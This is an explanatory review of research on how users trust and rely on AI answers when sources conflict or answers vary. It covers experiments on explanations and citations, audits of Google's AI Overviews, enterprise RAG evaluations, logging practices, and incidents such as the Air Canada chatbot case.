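In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants who noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself often asked it more questions. When it dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, one participant questioned it three more times and reached the right answer. Another said they trusted ChatGPT less because it was inconsistent on simple questions.

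The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions with the help of prepared responses from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this and received no feedback. The responses came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither. The table gives the percentage of participants whose final answer matched Theta's:

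| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | +3.0 |

The negative differences arise because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources made people rely on Theta more appropriately, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

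The best design depends on how often the system is right. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, people were right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. The two designs would lead to equal accuracy if Theta were right about 57% of the time, and above that, adding an explanation would help more than it hurt. Based on the same figures, people using a system that was right 90% of the time would be right 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with both.

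Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. People still accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't.

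Kim and colleagues didn't introduce these contradictions themselves, so differences between the questions may explain part of the effect. The contradictory explanations also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer, and readers may have benefited from those facts rather than from the contradiction itself. An agent that only reported "some sources disagree" might help them much less than one that gave both figures and their dates.

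Sources can work only if people use them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, while those who had links but didn't click were right 24.2% of the time. More careful people may have clicked more, which could explain the difference. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it. However, the linked pages in the study were mostly accurate. If the shop's agent linked to the old returns page, a customer who checked would see "30 days" there too.

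*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly found that model-written explanations increased both trust and reliance, while retrieved passages reduced reliance and tended to make people reject too many answers.

### Showing people several answers

A system can deliberately show users its inconsistency by answering the same question more than once. In an early test, described in *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave an answer, read one, two or three passages written with GPT-3.5, and then answered three questions about the subject. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany.

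Contradictory passages lowered people's ratings of the AI's ability by about 0.16 standard deviations. Raw comprehension scores were similar, but after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how many of the passages were right, contradictory passages raised comprehension by about 0.13 standard deviations. The gain appeared with two passages but not with three, perhaps because three passages produce a majority. One participant was confident the answer was Germany because two of the three passages named it. The shop's customer would make the same mistake if she saw three sources and two gave 30 days.

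Lee and colleagues also counted how many people who had started with a different answer switched to the AI's. Combining their groups gives these figures:

| What people read | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The disagreement made people less likely to follow the majority, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong, so they got no better at telling which answer to accept. The groups were small and there was only one question, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

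Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed each of 19 people a single GPT-4 answer to a question and, separately, two sets of ten answers to it. Trust ratings did not differ significantly. In interviews, some participants said they took agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy. One said frequent disagreement would lower their trust, but also felt that varied answers showed the extent of the model's knowledge.

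Agreement among answers was a poor guide to correctness in one of their own examples, a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. The correct answer was Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, even though the puzzle describes her as the oldest in her family.

Do and Geyer tried marking doubtful content instead. They gave 148 employees of their company short AI-written biographies in which, on average, 43% of the facts were wrong, and asked them to judge whether statements were true. Some saw the false parts highlighted, while others saw a version with those parts removed or replaced by vaguer wording, such as "another country" for "Paris".

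People judged 66% of statements correctly when the errors were highlighted, 86% when they were removed and 90% when they were replaced with vaguer wording. Those who saw the unmarked original scored 78%, which wasn't significantly different from any other group. Removing the errors or making them vaguer also raised trust from 3.2 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, which was justified because the answers were more accurate.

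But human checkers had already identified which facts were false, and a system with an unresolved conflict doesn't have that information. If the shop's agent doubted the new page and hid it, the customer would see a confident "30 days" with no warning. Hiding information makes sense when the system can identify the error, but it is better to show users a conflict the system can't settle.

No published experiment seems to have measured what people do when an agent shows them two conflicting sources with their dates. The two-part answers from Pham and Tran would suit such an experiment.

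### When lower trust is the right response

These results suggest that visible inconsistency can reduce people's trust in a system and can also help them judge its answers. Both may be true at once, because people are sometimes right to trust a system less.

Suppose the customer knows that the agent is right about returns 70% of the time and that its errors are independent. She asks twice. Both answers are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the answers match, the chance that they are right is 0.49 ÷ 0.58, or 84%. If they differ, each has a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong date would do enough harm that she needs 75% certainty, as in the earlier example, she can act on two matching answers but should check the date if the answers differ.

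This works only when the errors are independent. If the agent reads the same old page both times, the second "30 days" gives her no new information, so the chance that it is right stays at 70%.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, so a fall in trust can improve calibration or leave trust too low. Suppose an agent gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and its users accept them all. After seeing some contradictions, one group checks more carefully and accepts 88 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones. Another group loses confidence in all the answers and accepts 45 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Both groups might give the agent the same lower rating, but the first now correctly accepts or rejects 96 answers and the second only 50. Users might still find some of the right answers they rejected by checking elsewhere.

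Researchers have to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately to tell these outcomes apart. Lee and colleagues' switching figures look more like a general loss of confidence. Kim and colleagues found that contradictions reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but none of their explanations for right answers contained contradictions, so they couldn't tell whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers. The evidence that inconsistency lowers trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves users' judgement.

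### Trust over time and after a correction

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. The few that followed people for longer, or measured trust repeatedly, mostly found that trust rose. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with a model's help, and their trust in it rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed participants for a month. The share of their conversation that expressed agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in week four, while their independent reasoning didn't improve. Agreement isn't the same as trust, and neither study was designed to test contradictory answers. No published study appears to have tracked users for weeks while an agent contradicted itself.

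*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared three ways of correcting a single error by a social chatbot: a correction from the chatbot itself, from a web page, or from an expert chatbot. All three changed people's beliefs equally well, but only self-correction avoided damaging the chatbot's credibility. Participants tended to see the error as an honest mistake made with incomplete information. Even so, some people's trust didn't return to its earlier level.

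For an agent with conflicting sources, this favours an open correction, such as "I told you 30 days earlier, but that came from an old page. The current limit is 14 days." The agent can do this only if it finds the error and still has a record of what it said. Otherwise the customer may learn the right deadline from the website or staff, the kind of correction that hurt the chatbot's credibility.

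Corrections may work less well when repeated. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a review of research on robots, reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise lowers trust more sharply than simpler attempts at repair. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which no repair strategy fully restored trust after several failures, but notes that the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover. These findings may not fully apply to chat agents, because a robot's failure is easier to see than a wrong date in a chat window.

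Some people may not withdraw trust after each error. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, a 2026 ethnographic study, found that participants weighed what an AI tool let them do against the possible consequences of a mistake. A customer who has seen a shop's agent contradict itself might still ask it about cheap sandals, but phone the staff before returning expensive boots.

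## What has been measured in deployed systems

To show that conflicts cause a deployed agent to lose users, a researcher would have to know, for each answer, whether the sources conflicted, whether the answer was wrong, and what the user did next. Studies of live products mostly measure one of these at a time. Many examine search engines, because anyone can send a search engine the same question twice and record the results.

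### Two answers on the same page

Google often places two kinds of direct answer near the top of its results. A featured snippet is a passage usually taken from a single web page. An AI Overview is a summary that a language model writes from several pages. Hu, Baumann and colleagues measured how often the two disagree when both appear in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025). They studied searches about baby care and pregnancy because people search for these topics often and a wrong answer can do serious harm.

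The researchers took 1,037 questions from a public log of real Bing searches. They added 471 yes-or-no questions in neutral, positive and negative wordings, such as whether it is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants to have juice. On 8 and 9 April 2025, their software sent all 1,508 questions to Google from a New York address without logging in. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the questions and a snippet for 32.5%, and both appeared for 322 questions.

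Three annotators judged whether the two answers were consistent. A pair passed if one answer only added detail to the other or put the same information in different words. On a shared sample of 100, the annotators' agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google also highlights part of most answers, so the researchers compared the highlighted words separately, as a hurried reader might:

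| Type of inconsistency | Full answers | Highlighted text only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites, such as "safe" and "unsafe" | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Numbers that don't match, such as ages or durations | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatches, such as a condition that only one answer mentions | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Total | 32.3% | 40.7% |

The paper's abstract reports a total of 33% for full answers, which is about 104 pages, or 7% of all the searches. More than half of the inconsistencies were mismatched numbers, as were more than half of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues found in Wikipedia. Mismatched numbers were most common for "when" questions, where 57.4% of the pairs gave different figures.

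This definition of inconsistency covers more than knowledge conflicts. The third type includes pairs whose answers address different aspects of the topic and can both be true. Without that type, the rate falls to 20.5%. If all the remaining pairs were incompatible, at least one answer would be wrong on about a fifth of the pages. But Hu and colleagues didn't check the answers against medical guidance, so the audit can't show which feature was wrong or how often.

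Hu and colleagues also did not establish why the answers differed. On one page, the two features gave conflicting advice about eating feta cheese during pregnancy, which matters because feta can carry listeria, which can cause miscarriage. The web pages behind the answers may have contradicted each other, or they may have been right about different cases, such as cheese made from pasteurised and unpasteurised milk. The model may also have misreported the pages. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis in which the cited sources did not support one in nine claims in AI Overviews. Separating these causes would require comparing each answer with the pages behind it, but Hu and colleagues instead classified the websites by type and credibility.

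The audit may also understate how often the model's output disagrees with the snippets. The pages' code contained 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. Of these, 31% agreed with the snippet on the same page, compared with 67% of the visible overviews. Google may have hidden them for reasons other than the disagreement, since many were off topic or contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccine material.

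Hu and colleagues suggest that such inconsistencies may erode trust, but they didn't observe any users. They cite a 2024 survey in which only 42% of pregnant women said they checked what they found online with their doctors. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets advised consulting a professional.

### Repeated searches

In January 2026 the *Guardian* asked charities and medical experts to review Google's AI Overviews on health. Search Engine Journal summarises their findings in *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. The *Guardian* also reported that the same search could give different summaries at different times, drawn from different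 sources.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It also said the "vast majority" of overviews were factual and about as accurate as featured snippets. eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026) reports that Google removed several of the health summaries within days. The newspaper's examples are good evidence that errors occurred, but can't show how often they occur, because journalists look for striking cases.

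Google's comparison with snippets could be true even though the two features often disagree. If each feature were wrong on 16% of pages, but never on the same ones, they would be equally accurate and still contradict each other on 32% of pages.

*Invisible to the Machine* (2026) measured how much four live systems vary when someone repeats a request for restaurant, cafe or bar recommendations. The overlap between two responses, calculated in the same way as the document overlap earlier, averaged 45% for Gemini, 40% for Perplexity, 29% for OpenAI and 22% for Claude. Rewording the request lowered the overlap to 30% for Gemini and 19% for Perplexity. When the researchers repeated some queries two weeks later, the overlap was about the same as between repeats in the same period, so the variation came mostly from chance in how the systems answer, not from changes on the web.

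*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in about 12,000 requests for product recommendations. The recommended brands overlapped by 50% to 61% between word-for-word repeats of a request, but by only 29% after a small change in wording, such as "best" to "top". All four authors work for the company unusual.ai.

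These figures measure inconsistency, not error, since two different lists of good restaurants can both be right. Changes in the sources are also hard to interpret. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved quite different sources while the answers stayed similar in wording. That may be reassuring for a general summary, but similarly worded answers can still contradict each other, as in "You have 14 days to return your shoes" and "You have 30 days to return your shoes."

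AI search appears to change its sources more than ordinary search does. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Kirsten and colleagues that used 4,706 queries from the United States and Germany. Over two months, the source pages for AI Overviews overlapped by 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) also found AI search less consistent in its sources, both when the researchers changed the device or location and when they changed nothing.

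*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) comes closer to testing whether retrieval makes answers themselves less consistent. The researchers repeated questions from two benchmarks with fixed answer options, so a different choice was a real change of answer. They used both the chat products that the public sees and the interface that developers use, known as an API. These are the percentages of questions with inconsistent answers:

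| Benchmark and access | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, chat product | 14.7 | 21.2 |
| BBQ, API | 13.1 | 19.2 |
| Safety-Bench, chat product | 12.3 | 8.4 |
| Safety-Bench, API | 6.4 | 12.8 |

Search increased inconsistency in three of the four cases. Conflicting web pages could explain this, but so could pages that differed without conflicting, because search changes what the model reads in either case. The chat product and the API also gave different results, so an operator who tests a model only through the API may misjudge how consistent it will be for users.

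How a person words a question can also matter. In January 2026 the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, compared neutral Google searches on two conspiracy theories with searches worded as a believer might write them. The believers' wording produced notably different overviews. Hu and colleagues had found no significant link between the tone of a pregnancy question and the tone of the overview. But replacing "safe" with "unsafe" changes a search less than adding a conspiracy theory's vocabulary, which may lead the retriever to different websites.

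### A pilot at Bloomberg

Outsiders can't see every passage a live system gives its model, but the company running the system can record them. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at Bloomberg, the financial information company, that searched wikis, policy manuals, help articles and product documentation. In a one-month pilot, 55 people in roles such as support, operations and compliance asked it roughly 4,000 questions.

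Such a collection could easily contain contradictions, but the researchers studied citations instead. They found that the assistant repeatedly invented links, cited real documents that didn't contain the claim, and cited documents so long that users couldn't find the relevant passage. The pilot's prompt included instructions for when the documents didn't contain an answer, but not for when they contradicted each other.

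EvidenT, the system they built in response, first has a model copy relevant passages word for word. A program then checks what share of each passage's five-word sequences appears in the document it cites. A passage of 24 words has 20 such sequences, so if 15 of them appear in the document, the overlap is 75%. The program keeps passages with an overlap above 70% and trims those below it to the matching part. If nothing matches, it searches the other retrieved documents for the passage, then corrects the citation if it finds the passage and drops the passage if it doesn't. The model then writes the answer from the remaining passages in a second call.

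Kabra and colleagues tested this on about 500 questions from the pilot. With Llama-3.3-70B, the share of answers that cited at least one document chosen by experts rose from 73% to 93%. The share with a link to a page that the search hadn't returned fell from 18% to zero. They call the second measure "hallucination", although it covers only invented links. Like LinkedIn's check for hallucination, EvidenT would let through a claim copied from an outdated page.

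Bloomberg later ran the system for five months with more than 200 employees. Positive feedback was 28% higher than for the earlier assistant. This is a relative increase, so without the starting rate it could mean a rise from 50% to 64% or from 70% to 90%. Ninety percent of users kept using the system, though retention measures use more than trust. Kabra and colleagues caution that search quality, the interface and the mix of users can also affect these figures, so the better citations may not have caused the improvement.

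### When standard scores miss a failure

An answer can match its source and still fail to solve a customer's problem. Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, report this in live technical support at Dell. Some answers were rated successful on standard metrics even though the assistant had misread an error code, ignored the required order of steps or lost track of the customer's issue. The researchers don't report how many answers failed this way.

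They give a firmware update as an example. A help article states that the customer must install version 2.14 of some software before applying a patch. The assistant retrieves the right article but recommends applying the patch immediately. The patch is real, but a customer who follows this advice may be no better off.

Chhabra and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 score answers on eight points, using the case description and earlier conversation as well as the retrieved passages. They took 469 customer turns from six months of support logs and had two models answer each one. For the 232 longer queries, the average scores out of 1 were:

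| Measure | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Standard faithfulness | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Standard relevance | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| New score: passages support the answer | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| New score: steps fit the case | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| New score: weighted total | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The first and third rows are both meant to measure whether the retrieved text supports the answer, yet they rank the models in opposite order. An operator who relied on faithfulness alone could choose a different model depending on the scoring method. Two experts checked the new scores on 60 turns and agreed with GPT-4 on 84% to 91% of judgements, which is some reason to prefer the new method.

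The customers' problems were real, but no customer tried these answers. GPT-4 estimated whether the steps would have worked. Chhabra and colleagues report that the total score correlates strongly with helpfulness (r = 0.82) and take this as a sign that the total reflects users' experience. But GPT-4 gave both scores, and helpfulness makes up 15% of the total, so some correlation was inevitable.

The researchers mention that retrieved evidence may mix outdated and current policies. Their retrieval score penalises outdated documents, but also documents for the wrong product or environment, so a low score doesn't show that documents conflict. EnterpriseRAG, the benchmark built from company logs in China, counted conflicts directly but didn't track what happened to users.

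### A contradicted policy and an invented one

Individual incidents can link a wrong answer to a customer's loss more clearly than these studies do. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, who booked a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* explains that the chatbot's reply also linked to the airline's bereavement page, which contradicted this advice.

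Moffatt paid full fare and applied for a partial refund. According to Foster and Company, the airline refused because its bereavement page ruled out applications after travel, but admitted that the chatbot had been misleading. The tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". It awarded Moffatt $650.88, which Thompson (2024) describes as essentially the difference between the two fares.

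The case links a contradiction, a false answer and a financial loss, but it doesn't show that a knowledge conflict caused the false answer. The chatbot may have held an old copy of the policy, followed a badly written script or had no access to the page. It may not have used a large language model, since OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of that month. The tribunal didn't need to settle any of this to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

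In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out when they moved between computers. In an email quoted by eWeek, a support bot called Sam told one of them that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". Fortune reports that no such policy existed and that cofounder Michael Truell acknowledged the mistake on Reddit.

Correcting outdated pages might have prevented the Air Canada error, but it wouldn't have helped here because the rule wasn't based on any real policy. Checking that each claim has a supporting passage, as EvidenT does, would have been more useful.

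The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* records that the invented policy reportedly led users to cancel their subscriptions. Even if it did, a count of cancellations doesn't show whether those users lost trust in the bot. Users who work on several computers had a good reason to cancel if they believed that the product allowed only one. Others may have left because of the logouts, or because the company hadn't told them that Sam was a bot.

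### What an operator would need to log

Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health advice causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it. Outsiders therefore often can't investigate. The operator could keep a record, but a log of questions and answers alone isn't enough to find the cause of an error.

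*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* shows how difficult this is even with much fuller records. Its automatic method uses the correct answers, the source documents and the passages at each stage to identify which part of a system caused an error. It agreed with human annotators on 57.8% of 377 errors. The method does not cover faults in the document collection. It first checks whether the generator received enough information to answer and, if so, attributes the error to the generator. It would probably attribute the error to the generator if the shop's agent read both returns pages and answered "30 days", and to the retriever if the agent found only the old page. Neither result would show staff that they need to remove the old page.

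To connect errors and lost customers to conflicts, an operator would need to log at least the following for each answer:

- the question, the time, and an identifier that links a customer's conversations
- every passage, memory and tool result that the model received, in order, with its version and date
- relevant passages that the search found but left out
- the versions and settings of the model, the system prompt and the search index
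- the answer, the source of each claim, and whether the answer mentioned a disagreement
- the correct answer at that time, which staff could establish for a random sample
- what the customer did next, such as asking again, opening a source, contacting staff or cancelling

The sample has to be random because complaints come only from customers who noticed a problem. These records would show conflicts between documents, memories and tools. To find conflicts with the model's own knowledge, staff could ask it a sample of the questions without any context, as Varlamov and colleagues did in their experiments.

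A conflict found alongside a wrong answer may not have caused it, but staff can test this by running the query again without the outdated passage.

In the earlier example of 1,000 queries, staff would have to rerun all 200 that involved a conflict, both with and without the outdated passages. If they reran only the 80 that had gone wrong, and each had a 40% chance of going wrong on any run, about 48 would come out right even if nobody had changed anything. Staff might then credit the correction for all 48. The test also depends on saved copies of the documents and tool results because, as *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* points out, setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop the search index or outside services from changing.

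It is harder to tell whether a conflict caused a customer to leave, because the customer's experience can't be repeated without the conflict. Comparing customers who encountered a conflict with those who didn't could mislead. If the conflict is about returns, for example, the customers who encountered it may already have been unhappy with what they bought. Staff with many outdated pages to correct could make a fairer comparison. After fixing any pages that could cause serious harm, they could correct the rest in random order and compare customers who asked about topics on corrected pages with those who asked about topics on pages still waiting.

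This would take a lot of customers. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

people, where *p* is the average share who stay and *d* is the difference between the groups. To detect a fall from 70% to 68%, that is 16 × 0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 0.02², or about 8,600 customers in each group. The number would be higher if most of them had asked about the same few pages. Bloomberg's five-month deployment had just over 200 users, so it could have revealed only a very large effect.

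A difference in customer retention wouldn't measure trust, because an accurate answer can also lead a customer to leave. A customer who correctly learns that she has only 14 days to return her shoes may buy them from a shop that gives her 30. The operator would have to ask her to find out whether she left because she no longer believed the agent.
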